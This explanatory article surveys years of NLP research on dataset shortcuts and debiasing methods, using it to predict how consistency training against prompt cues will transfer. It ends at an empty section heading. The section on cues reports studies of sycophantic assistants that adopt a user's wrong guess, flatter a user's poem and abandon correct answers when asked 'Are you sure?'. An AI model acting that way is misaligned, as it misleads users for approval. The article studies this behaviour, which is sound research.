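# What the history of shortcut debiasing in NLP predicts for consistency training against cues

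## Dataset shortcuts, prompt cues and what counts as transfer

Language models learn from examples, and they often pick up a rule that fits the examples without being the rule their makers had in mind. A *shortcut* is a feature of that sort: it predicts the label in the training data but does not determine the right answer. From about 2017 researchers found shortcuts in the standard datasets for language understanding. They then spent years on *debiasing*, meaning changes to the data or the training that should make a model rely less on a shortcut. ("Bias" in this work means a systematic tie between a feature and an answer, not social prejudice.)

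Similarly, chat assistants often adopt a guess that the user mentions, whether it is right or wrong. *Consistency training* tackles this by training a model to behave on a prompt with such a hint as it does on the same prompt without it. With both remedies, it is unclear whether a model that has learned to ignore one misleading feature also becomes less influenced by others. Researchers have tested this for longer in debiased language-understanding models, so their results are a natural starting point for predicting how well consistency training will transfer to new cues.

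### Shortcuts in two language tasks

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a *premise* sentence entails a *hypothesis* sentence, contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled "neutral". One premise in the Stanford dataset SNLI describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. It entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock" and contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The hypothesis that she sells the sticks to support her family is neutral.

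To build SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label, and the workers fell into habits. They tended to use negation to contradict a caption, add a purpose to make a neutral sentence, and replace specific words with vaguer ones to write an entailed sentence. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced some of this to the instructions, where a sample answer turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors" and both words became markers of entailment.

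They measured the problem by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. A model that never sees the premise cannot be doing inference, so it should do no better than always guessing the most common label, which scores 34% on SNLI. The classifier scored 67% on SNLI and 52 to 54% on MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text and a baseline of 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran much the same test on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six. On one of them, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models that read both sentences.

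A dataset can contain a shortcut that full models don't use. To check, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled each item correctly. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. Removing the easy items might not have helped. If every contradiction containing "no" were removed, the word would then indicate one of the other two labels, which is a new shortcut. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on NLI data written by language models instead of crowd workers.

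In extractive question answering, a model answers a question by returning a span of a given passage. The usual dataset was SQuAD, which has over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. One question is which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer is John Elway. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a sentence to the end of the paragraph saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. A strong system at the time then changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

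A program built the distractors by rule. It replaced names, numbers and adjectives in the question with similar terms or opposites, added a fake answer of the right type, and turned the result into a statement, which crowd workers then tidied up. The statement shares many words with the question but does not answer it. Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score, which measures overlap between the predicted and true answers, fell from 75 to 36. When the four systems studied closely failed, the wrong answer nearly always came from the distractor. People's F1 score fell by about three points when each paragraph contained one randomly chosen distractor.

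A third line of work began with a guess about which shortcut models had learned. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models look at whether the words of the hypothesis already occur in the premise. They wrote down three versions of the rule, each a special case of the one before:

- *Lexical overlap*: a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. This wrongly gives "The doctor was paid by the actor", therefore "The doctor paid the actor".
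- *Subsequence*: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced", therefore "The actor danced".
- *Constituent*: a premise entails any complete phrase in its grammatical structure. "If the artist slept, the actor ran", therefore "The artist slept".

Their test set, HANS, is a *challenge set*, a test set built so that a given shortcut produces wrong answers. For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then filled each template 1,000 times, for a total of 30,000 pairs. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so that a model could not pick out the false hypotheses by how odd they sounded.

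Four models trained on MultiNLI scored well on its test set but labelled nearly everything in HANS as entailment. On the HANS pairs where that label was wrong, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, where chance is 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object. But it didn't follow one rule consistently, since it correctly rejected entailment in 49% of the cases where the hypothesis comes from inside an if-clause.

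### Cues and sycophancy

Suppose a user asks an assistant what −8 × (−4) is, with the options (A) −4, (B) 4, (C) 32 and (D) −32. This question alone is the *clean prompt*, and the assistant answers C. The user then adds "I think the answer is B", which makes it a *cued prompt*, and the assistant answers B. The added sentence is a *cue*, text that points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it.

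*Cue following* means giving the cued answer because of the cue. Showing this requires comparison with the clean prompt, since the model might have given the same answer without the cue. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, therefore subtract the rate at which the model picks the same wrong option with no cue present. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, instead test wrong cues only on questions that the model gets right on the clean prompt, and count how many answers change to the cued option.

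Following a user's stated guess is one form of *sycophancy*, which *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes as a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. In the paper's tests on assistants of that year, accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The assistants also praised a poem more when the user claimed to have written it, and dropped correct answers when asked "Are you sure?".

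Other authors define sycophancy differently. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, count five main ways of measuring it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies of behavior ranging from agreeing with false statements to endorsing a user's conduct in a personal quarrel.

Cue following and sycophancy overlap, but each can occur without the other. A model that praises a bad poem is sycophantic, even though no cue points it to an answer. Chua and colleagues test cues that express nobody's opinion, so a model that follows them is not flattering anyone. One cue is a black square that appears beside the right answer in every worked example and beside a wrong answer in the final question. Another is an irrelevant fact about the first letter of an option.

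### Four things "it generalizes" can mean

If researchers train a model to ignore "I think the answer is B" when that sentence comes before the question, they could use any of four tests to support a claim that the training generalizes.

| Claim | What the test prompt contains |
|---|---|
| New questions | The same sentence in the same place, before a question not used in training |
| New wordings | "I believe the best solution is B, any disagreements?", still before the question |
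| New positions | "I think the answer is B", now after the answer options |
| New cue types | A worked example with a wrong label, or an irrelevant fact about option B |

Results on the four can differ widely. Gupta and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after one kind of consistency training, always on questions it had not trained on. When the cue came before the question, as it had in training, the method removed 92% of wrong-cue following for familiar phrasings and 93% for three new ones. The training phrasings came from 51 templates, so the new ones were not very different from what the model had seen. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, the method removed only 7%. On a separate test set, where cue positions vary, the model's following of five other cue types fell from 42% to 33%, a cut of a little under a quarter. Gupta and colleagues ask that evaluations state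 whether "held-out" means new questions or new cue types.

Jia and Liang had run into the same problem in 2017. They retrained a question-answering system on paragraphs with a distractor sentence added at the end, and its F1 score on distractor tests rose from 35 to 70. When they moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used a different set of fake answers, the retrained system scored 39 and the original scored 34. They thought the retrained system had learned to skip the last sentence and reject the particular fake answers it had seen. They made both changes at once, so the test can't show how much each one mattered. But it does show that a fix can work on new questions and still lose nearly all its benefit when the same trick is changed slightly.

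Only the fourth claim concerns a *held-out cue type*, a kind of cue that training never included. The boundaries between types are partly a matter of judgement. An earlier answer planted in the assistant's own voice names an option, much as a user's guess does. The black squares are less like a user's guess, and "Are you sure?" names no option. An average over held-out types therefore depends a good deal on which types the testers chose.

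The *transfer ratio* puts a number on this fourth claim. Write the proportional reduction in cue following as

reduction = 1 − (rate after training ÷ rate before training)

and divide the reduction for held-out cue types by the reduction for the trained cue. In an invented case, a model follows the trained cue on 60% of questions before training and 12% after, a reduction of 0.80. Averaged over the held-out types, following goes from 40% to 28%, a reduction of 0.30. The transfer ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.38. A value of 1 would mean that the fix works as well on new types as on the trained one, 0 that nothing carries over, and a negative value that the held-out cues have become more effective. Proportions are the fairer basis because cues differ in strength to begin with. Held-out cues that start at 40% cannot fall by the 48 points that the trained cue lost.

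The ratio needs to be reported with the numbers used to compute it. If training cuts the influence of the trained cue by 10% and of the others by 9%, the ratio is 0.9 even though the fix barely helps. The average can also hide opposite movements. For example, two held-out types that go from 40% to 8% and from 40% to 48% give the same 0.38 as above. The ratio also excludes correct cues, so a model that disregards every hint, good or bad, can score a perfect 1. We need a separate measurement to tell whether a fix is *selective*, cutting the influence of wrong cues much more than that of correct ones.

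### How far the two settings match

Debiasing and consistency training both try to make a model ignore a feature it has been using, even though the feature carries some useful information. Entailed sentences often reuse the words of the premise, and users are sometimes right. Ignoring the feature completely is therefore a cruder goal than the one people want, but it is easier to write into a training objective.

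One difference between prompt cues and dataset shortcuts is that a trainer can remove a cue and compare the model's responses with and without it. Deleting "I think the answer is B" leaves a complete question with the same right answer. Chua and colleagues use the model's own response to that clean prompt as the training target, so they need no answer key. Word overlap can't be removed this way. "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor" share words because of what they are about, and removing those words would leave no inference to judge. Debiasing researchers had to get their training signal elsewhere, for instance from new data or a deliberately weak model given only the shortcut.

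Some cases don't fit this distinction. A SQuAD distractor is as easy to delete as a cue. Conversely, the tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the list involves no added text, and Chua and colleagues suspect this is why their training barely changed it.

The other difference is where the shortcut comes from. NLI models learned theirs largely from the labelled task data. In MultiNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) shows that training on labelled data made the shortcut worse. Before seeing any labelled pairs, the pretrained model RoBERTa-large scored a modest 62.6% on HANS when NLI was presented as a fill-in-the-blank task. After training on 512 MultiNLI examples per label, it scored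 54.8%, even though its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI items rose from 51% to 84%. Its accuracy on the overlapping pairs where entailment is the wrong label fell below 10%.

Assistants follow cues before consistency training begins, and the reason is still in dispute. Sharma and colleagues found that human raters' preferences, which developers use to train assistants, tend to favour responses that match the user's views. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. Every base model they tested already deferred to a claim in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable source's. Giving way when a user objects in conversation came mostly from the later training.

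Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also find in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that most base models follow cues in plain text. About 200 generic assistant examples without cues were enough to bring out the behaviour in chat format.

An NLI model can learn several separate shortcuts from one dataset, and a fix aimed at word overlap does not train it to stop treating "no" as a sign of contradiction. But if an assistant's responses to different cues all come from one earlier tendency, training on a single cue might weaken them all, as long as it changes that tendency and not just the response to the sentence "I think the answer is B".

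## Debiasing against a named shortcut

One way to stop a model from relying on a shortcut is to describe the shortcut precisely, find the training examples it solves, and make the model learn less from them. From 2019, several groups built methods on this idea. These methods first train a *bias-only model*, a weak model that learns to predict the label from the shortcut features alone. They then train the main model on the full examples, using the bias-only model's predictions to adjust the *loss*, the number that training reduces. They discard the bias-only model at test time.

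This kind of debiasing requires researchers to name the shortcut first. For word overlap in NLI, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) used a linear classifier with five features, two of which correspond to the lexical overlap and subsequence rules from HANS. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) added a feature for the constituent rule. HANS therefore tests the same shortcut that the researchers were targeting. A gain on HANS corresponds to the reduction for the trained cue in consistency training, which is the denominator of the transfer ratio.

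### Giving easy examples less weight

Write p(k) for the probability that the main model gives to label k, b(k) for the bias-only model's probability, and y for the correct label. Ordinary training minimizes the average over all examples of

loss = −log p(y)

*Example reweighting* multiplies each example's loss by the probability that the bias-only model gives to the wrong labels:

loss = −(1 − b(y)) × log p(y)

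An example gets 0.2 of its normal weight if the bias-only model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.8, and 0.9 of its normal weight if that probability is 0.1.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' *debiased focal loss* raises that weight to a power:

loss = −(1 − b(y))^γ × log p(y)

Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary training, and 1 gives reweighting. Their default is 2, which turns the two weights above into 0.04 and 0.81, so the example that the shortcut solves nearly drops out. They also train both models at once instead of in two stages, and block the bias-only model's loss from changing parts the two models share.

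### Product of experts

The other family of methods leaves the weights alone and combines the two models' predictions during training. In a *product of experts*, the combined probability of label k is

q(k) = p(k) × b(k) ÷ Σⱼ p(j) × b(j)

and the loss is −log q(y). Only the main model's parameters change in response.

Suppose the main model gives three labels the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the bias-only model gives them (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Multiplying the two probabilities for each label gives 0.40, 0.03 and 0.02, which add up to 0.45. Dividing each product by that sum gives a combined prediction of about (0.89, 0.07, 0.04).

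The effect on learning depends on the *gradient*, which sets how far each training step moves the model. A model scores each label and converts the scores into probabilities. In a product of experts, each step raises the correct label's score in proportion to 1 − q(y) and lowers every other label's score in proportion to q(k), where q is the experts' combined probability. Ordinary training uses the model's own probability, p, instead of q.

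| | Main model alone | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| *First label correct (shortcut right)* | | |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Upward push on first label | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| *Second label correct (shortcut wrong)* | | |
| Loss | 1.20 | 2.71 |
| Upward push on second label | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Downward push on first label | 0.50 | 0.89 |

When the shortcut is right, the main model learns less than a quarter as much from the example as it otherwise would. When the shortcut is wrong, the loss more than doubles, but the gradient towards the correct label grows by only a third, because it can never exceed 1. Most of the method's effect therefore comes from reducing how much the main model learns from examples the shortcut gets right. The gradient is zero if the bias-only model is certain and right, and training is unchanged if the bias-only model gives every label the same probability.

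According to *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), if this training works perfectly, the main model's probability for each label becomes proportional to the label's true probability given the whole example, divided by b(k). Suppose word overlap is the only evidence in a pair and makes entailment 80% likely, with the other two labels at 10% each. Dividing 0.8 by 0.8 and each 0.1 by 0.1 leaves the three labels equal, so the main model has learned nothing from overlap. In pairs where the rest of the example adds evidence, the main model still uses that evidence.

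The derivation assumes that, once the label is known, the shortcut features carry no information about the rest of the example. Clark and colleagues built a dataset that breaks this assumption. They added a token that usually indicated the label to the start of most hypotheses, and another token to the end that showed whether the first was reliable. The bias-only model saw only the first token. When that token was random, the label it indicated should have received a third of the probability, but a main model trained by product of experts gave it 22.5%. The main model had learned to offset the bias-only model's mistakes, and it kept doing so after they removed the bias-only model.

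### Learned-mixin and residual fitting

Clark and colleagues' *learned-mixin* lets the main model decide, for each example x, how much the bias-only model should count:

q(k) ∝ p(k) × b(k)^g(x)

The function g is never negative, and the main model learns it during training. A value of 1 gives the plain product, and 0 removes the bias-only model's contribution. In the two-token dataset, g went to 0 when the first token was unreliable and averaged 1.91 otherwise. The model gave the indicated label 34.5%, close to the ideal of one third.

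Unfortunately, the main model can also set g near 0 everywhere and learn the shortcut as usual. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

penalty = w × H(softmax(g(x) × log b))

H is entropy, which is highest when the labels are equally likely, and *softmax* rescales the terms so that they sum to 1. The penalty increases g, which makes the bias-only part more lopsided. The weight w was chosen on the test sets because no other suitable data was available, so the results with the penalty look better than they would on a new test.

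He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, reached the product of experts by another route. They add the two models' label scores together and train the main model to supply what the bias-only model's scores lack, its *residual*. Adding scores before converting them to probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities. Their version of the loss shows what the multiplication does:

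loss = −log p(y) + log Σₖ p(k) × b(k) + constant

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is largest when the main model puts its probability on the same labels as the bias-only model.

He and colleagues also tested the effect of making a shortcut more common in the training data, by inserting a label at the start of each SNLI hypothesis. When that label was reliably correct in 90% of the training examples but random at test time, an ordinarily trained model lost about 20% of its accuracy. With residual fitting, the drop was only about 5%, even though the bias-only model used the whole hypothesis and the researchers hadn't specified which words formed the shortcut. If the label is correct in every training example, no method of this kind can help, because the bias-only model predicts every label correctly and the main model receives no gradient.

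Example reweighting can fail earlier. In another of Clark and colleagues' tests, the added token nearly always named a *wrong* label, which ruled out one of the three labels. The bias-only model then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal. When the token was randomized at test time, reweighting raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 70.4%. The product of experts reached 77.3%, against 78.9% for a model trained without the shortcut.

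### Gains on HANS and losses on MultiNLI

These are the main results for BERT models trained on MultiNLI with word overlap as the named shortcut. Chance on HANS is 50%.

| Study and method | HANS accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Clark and colleagues* | | |
| Ordinary training | 62.4 | 84.2 |
| Example reweighting | 69.2 | 83.5 |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 83.0 |
| Learned-mixin | 64.0 | 84.3 |
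| Learned-mixin with penalty | 66.2 | 84.0 |
| *Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues* | | |
| Ordinary training | 61.9 | 84.5 |
| Product of experts | 66.3 | 84.2 |
| Debiased focal loss | 69.3 | 84.0 |

Every method helped, and the largest loss was 1.3 points. The simplest one did best in Clark and colleagues' comparison, but HANS scores vary by several points between repeat runs, so the ranking means little. When Xiong and colleagues ran four methods five times each with the same bias-only model, average HANS scores ranged from 65.5% to 68.4%, with standard deviations of up to 4 points. Tuning on the test set also affects scores. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reached 72.0% on HANS by choosing γ on HANS itself, but their MultiNLI score fell to 82.8%.

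All these gains are small compared with the error that remained. Reweighting cut the error rate on HANS from 37.6% to 30.8%, a proportional reduction of 0.18. Gupta and colleagues' consistency training removed 92% of wrong-cue following for its trained cue. The two figures measure different things, since a model can fail a HANS pair for reasons other than overlap. Still, a transfer ratio with 0.18 as its denominator would be sensitive to noise. If the HANS score after reweighting were two points lower by chance, the reduction would shrink by nearly a third.

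He and colleagues' HANS results look more dramatic because they are separate F1 scores for each class, which combine the share of that class's items the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. For pairs where overlap is misleading, residual fitting with handcrafted overlap features raised BERT's F1 from 8 to 71 on the lexical overlap rule, from 0.4 to 41 on the subsequence rule and from 12 to 61 on the constituent rule. F1 on the true entailments also rose, so the model had not simply started rejecting entailment for every pair. MultiNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.7%.

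Debiasing lowered overall accuracy more in weaker models. With the same features, an older model that compares words without regard to their order fell from 72.2% to 58.8% on MultiNLI. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found the same pattern with a different named shortcut, the wording of the hypothesis. On the "hard" part of SNLI, where a hypothesis-only classifier fails, debiased focal loss raised BERT's accuracy from 80.5% to 83.0%, but accuracy on the full test set fell by one point. InferSent, an older sentence-encoding model, gained four points on the hard part and lost almost eleven on the full set.

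Even for one method on one task, the effect on ordinary-data accuracy differs between studies. In fact verification, a model judges whether evidence supports a claim, and the shortcut is to judge by the claim's wording. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that product of experts raised BERT from 56.5% to 66.3% on a challenge set for this shortcut, with a slight gain on ordinary data. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) reports a rise from 57.9% to 61.7% on the challenge set and a loss of 2.5 points on ordinary data. Xiong and colleagues found a gain of 5.5 points on the challenge set and a loss of 3.1 on ordinary data.

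### Gains and costs in question answering

In SQuAD, the named shortcut was the word matching that Jia and Liang's distractors exploit. To capture it, Clark and colleagues used a bias-only model that scores each sentence by the words it shares with the question, giving rarer words more weight. Every word in the sentence then gets that score. Their main model was an updated version of BiDAF, a question-answering system older than BERT.

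Without debiasing, the model scored an F1 of 42.5 on paragraphs with distractors and 80.6 on ordinary SQuAD. Product of experts changed these scores to 47.2 and 78.6. Learned-mixin with the penalty scored 51.8 with distractors but only 75.9 on ordinary questions. Without the penalty it had no effect, because g dropped to an average of 0.13. Reweighting did not help either.

Part of that nine-point gain came from knowledge of the test set. Clark and colleagues had removed pronouns and numbers from the word matching because the distractors never share those with the question. With pronouns and numbers included, the best score was 48.3, with 74.1 on ordinary SQuAD. So naming the shortcut as "shared words" added about six points, and describing the distractors more exactly added another three or four. In both cases, they chose the penalty weight using the test set.

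The tradeoff was better on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The training set excluded all questions about locations, and the test set contained only those. The bias-only model saw only the type of name each word belonged to, such as a person or a place. Learned-mixin with the penalty raised the share of exactly correct answers from 41.2% to 47.8%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 59.3% to 57.7%. Product of experts raised the share of exactly correct answers by half as much, without lowering ordinary accuracy.

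The largest gain in this literature comes from a shortcut that researchers deliberately put into the data. *Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) trained BERT only on the 28,263 SQuAD questions whose answer is in the first sentence of the passage. The model's F1 on the full development set was 37.5, compared with 85.1 for a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions. It scored 85.8 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.1 when it was anywhere else.

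Their bias-only model is a rule that favors words in the first sentence. With learned-mixin, the overall score rose to 81.6, and the score on first-sentence questions fell by less than a point. Plain product of experts scored only 42.2, probably because the rule multiplies the odds of a first-sentence word by about 2.7, which is far too weak when every training answer is in the first sentence. The learned multiplier g averaged 7.4, which raises that factor to more than 1,600. Preferring the first sentence then did almost nothing to lower the main model's loss, so the model could lower it only by finding the right words within that sentence.

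When Ko and colleagues trained on all of SQuAD, the model scored 88.4 with learned-mixin and 88.6 without it. The ordinary test set has a similar spread of answer positions to the training set, so this result shows only that the method does little harm when the shortcut is mild. On news articles and real search queries, training on examples with the answer in the first sentence again caused large losses, and learned-mixin recovered about 16 points on each.

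Results were more mixed for a subtler position shortcut. In *Look to the Right*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) studied the answer's position relative to the nearest word shared with the question. They trained BERT only on examples where the answer comes after the shared word. On answers directly before it, F1 was 71.6, compared with 92.5 after training on all examples. Learned-mixin, with a bias-only model whose only input was which passage words occur in the question, raised F1 on these answers to 82.7 but lowered it by about two points on answers directly after the shared word. Product of experts with a cruder hand-written rule reduced F1 on answers directly before the shared word to 25.2, far below the 71.6 without debiasing.

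### Why accuracy falls on ordinary data

Some loss of accuracy is inherent in debiasing. A shortcut that works in the training data also works in a test set from the same source, so a model that doesn't use it loses some correct guesses.

Another part of the accuracy loss comes from having, in effect, less training data, because the model learns almost nothing from the examples that the shortcut solves. He and colleagues tested the extreme case by deleting every example that the bias-only model classified correctly. With the overlap features, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell to 51.7%, compared with 81.7% for residual fitting. Utama and colleagues traced most of the drop in MultiNLI accuracy under product of experts to the same kind of example. Putting the bias-only model back at test time restored the accuracy but also brought back the poor HANS score.

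Xiong and colleagues found a third cause, an overconfident bias-only model. Suppose there are two labels, and the first is 85% likely given the whole example. The ideal main model divides each label's probability by the probability the bias-only model gives it. If the bias-only model gives the first label 80%, that label still scores higher, 1.06 to 0.75. If it gives the first label 90%, the second label scores higher, 1.50 to 0.94, and the main model picks the less likely answer.

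They therefore calibrated the bias-only model, adjusting its probabilities to match how often it was right. When product of experts was used against word overlap, calibration raised MultiNLI accuracy from 82.8% to 84.1%, close to the 84.2% of ordinary training, and HANS accuracy from 68.1% to 70.7%. Their hypothesis-only model had instead been underconfident, and calibrating it lowered MultiNLI accuracy by half a point, as the theory predicts. At least for word overlap, then, most of the lost MultiNLI accuracy came from a correctable flaw in the bias-only model.

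Utama and colleagues' own remedy, *confidence regularization*, keeps all the examples and changes the target. They first train a teacher model in the ordinary way and record its probabilities a(k) for each example. Then they flatten these according to how well the bias-only model does:

t(k) = a(k)^(1 − b(y)) ÷ Σⱼ a(j)^(1 − b(y))

The main model, a fresh copy of the same network, learns to match the flattened targets:

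loss = −Σₖ t(k) × log p(k)

Suppose the teacher gives three labels probabilities of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and the first label is correct. If the bias-only model gives that label 0.8, the target becomes about (0.47, 0.26, 0.26). If it gives 0.1, the target stays close to the original, at (0.87, 0.06, 0.06). The first label has the highest probability in both cases, so the main model still learns the answer to the easy example, but with less confidence.

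On HANS, this raised BERT's accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1%, and it left MultiNLI accuracy at 84.3%. In the same experiments, product of experts gained as much on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the MultiNLI test set. Training a second model on the teacher's unflattened outputs, without a bias-only model, reached 64.4% on HANS, so not all of the improvement came from targeting overlap.

Confidence regularization also helped much less when the shortcut worked on most of the training data. Utama and colleagues trained models to tell whether two Quora questions are duplicates, a task where word overlap alone solves almost 80% of the training examples. Most of the flattened targets were therefore close to uniform and gave the model little to learn from. On the challenge set's non-duplicates, which have heavily overlapping words, confidence regularization raised accuracy from 9.8% to only 19.8%. Product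 of experts raised it to 49.9%, but its accuracy on the set's true duplicates fell from 96.9% to 71.0%, compared with a fall to 91.0% for confidence regularization.

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020), the same group tried another way to recover the lost examples. They gradually weaken the bias-only model's influence during training, so that the main model eventually learns from every example. They warn that the main model may then relearn the shortcut, and in their product-of-experts runs the HANS score did fall, from 68.5% to 66.8%.

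A small drop in accuracy can also mean that the bias-only model captured little of the shortcut. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that SNLI accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with the bias-only model, which saw only the hypothesis, fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. The bias-only model was right 45.8% of the time, so even a perfect classifier would agree with it on 45.8% of the items, and the debiased model had little agreement left to lose. But Gururangan and colleagues' simple classifier had scored 67% from SNLI hypotheses alone, so the bias-only model probably missed much of the shortcut.

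All these methods treat an example as suspect when the bias-only model gets it right. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, asked whether an ordinary BERT model uses the shortcut to solve such examples. They took items that both models classified correctly, removed one word at a time, and measured how much each removal lowered the score for the correct label. This gave each model a profile of the words it depended on. Two annotators judged 1,000 pairs of profiles as similar or different, and Amirkhani and Pilehvar used those judgments to set a similarity cutoff for the remaining pairs.

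On MultiNLI, the profiles differed for 32% of the items that both models got right, whether the weak model saw only the hypothesis or was a very small version of BERT. On fact verification, they differed for about a third of these items with the first kind of weak model and close to half with the second. In one MultiNLI item, the hypothesis-only model relied mostly on the word "never" to predict a contradiction, while the full model also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis. The two models relied on the same words more often in contradictions than in entailments.

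Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that reducing the weight of every example the bias-only model flags as biased wastes training data. They did not retrain a model with full weight on the flagged examples that the main model and the bias-only model handle differently, so how much is wasted is unknown. They also point out that a main model that ignores the bias-only model's shortcut may be using another one.

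## Debiased models tested on other shortcuts

A gain on HANS after debiasing against word overlap shows that the fix worked on its target. To find out whether it also helped with other shortcuts, researchers have to test the same model on shortcuts they didn't target. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) did this in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, using BERT trained on MultiNLI. They debiased each model against one of three shortcuts (word overlap, the wording of the hypothesis, or sentence length), with either example reweighting or product of experts, and ran all six models on the same tests.

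They took the bias-only model for overlap from Clark and colleagues. Their hypothesis-only model got 60.4% of MultiNLI items right. The length model used only the lengths of the two sentences and figures computed from those lengths. It scored 41.3%, six points above always guessing the most common label.

Four of the test sets each target one of these shortcuts:

- HANS targets word overlap.
- *Hard SNLI* contains the items that Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.
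- *Surface patterns* contains about 370 MultiNLI items where the wording points to the wrong label.
- *Length mismatch* pads sentences with empty phrases such as "and true is true".

Three more sets test related weaknesses. *Misleading words* has about 650 items that strongly mislead a simple classifier based on single words and word pairs. *Word replacement* replaces a few words in a sentence, for instance with synonyms or antonyms. *Swapped sentences* exchanges the premise and hypothesis, which should not change the label of a contradiction.

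The table gives accuracy in percent, as the median of three runs. "R" stands for reweighting and "P" for product of experts.

| Test set | No debiasing | Overlap, R | Overlap, P | Hypothesis, R | Hypothesis, P | Length, R | Length, P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 56.9 | 59.5 |
| Hard SNLI | 72.2 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 72.6 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| Surface patterns | 73.9 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 74.7 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 73.3 |
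| Length mismatch | 82.2 | 82.3 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.7 |
| Misleading words | 65.4 | 64.8 | 64.2 | 67.1 | 68.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Word replacement | 85.6 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Swapped sentences | 82.6 | 81.8 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| Ordinary MultiNLI | 83.5 | 84.2 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 80.3 | 80.9 |

Debiasing against overlap reduced errors on overlap but slightly increased errors on hypothesis wording. Under product of experts, the error rate on HANS fell from 36.2% to 29.0%, a proportional reduction of 0.20, while the error rate on surface patterns rose from 26.1% to 29.9%. If error rates are a proxy for cue following, the transfer ratio is about −0.7 for surface patterns and −0.1 for hard SNLI. The −0.7 is uncertain because it rests on about 14 answers, but accuracy fell on both sets under both methods, so positive transfer is unlikely.

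The gain on word replacement came from the overlap fix working on new sentences, not from transfer to a new shortcut. The two sentences in each pair share most of their words, so a model that equates overlap with entailment gets the contradictions wrong.

The other two fixes barely worked on their own targets, so a transfer ratio for them would be meaningless. They had larger effects on other shortcuts. Product of experts against hypothesis wording raised accuracy on misleading words by 3.5 points, perhaps because single words in the hypothesis helped define that set. Reweighting by length lowered HANS accuracy by 6.9 points. The model may have relied more on overlap once it could no longer use length, or it may simply have been worse at the task, since it also lost three points on ordinary MultiNLI.

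In this comparison, debiasing against hypothesis wording barely improved performance on HANS. He et al. found that debiasing with a hypothesis-only bias model helped somewhat on HANS, but less than using a bias model built on overlap features. All six of Liu et al.'s debiased models averaged slightly below ordinary BERT across four general NLI datasets.

### Which scores move together

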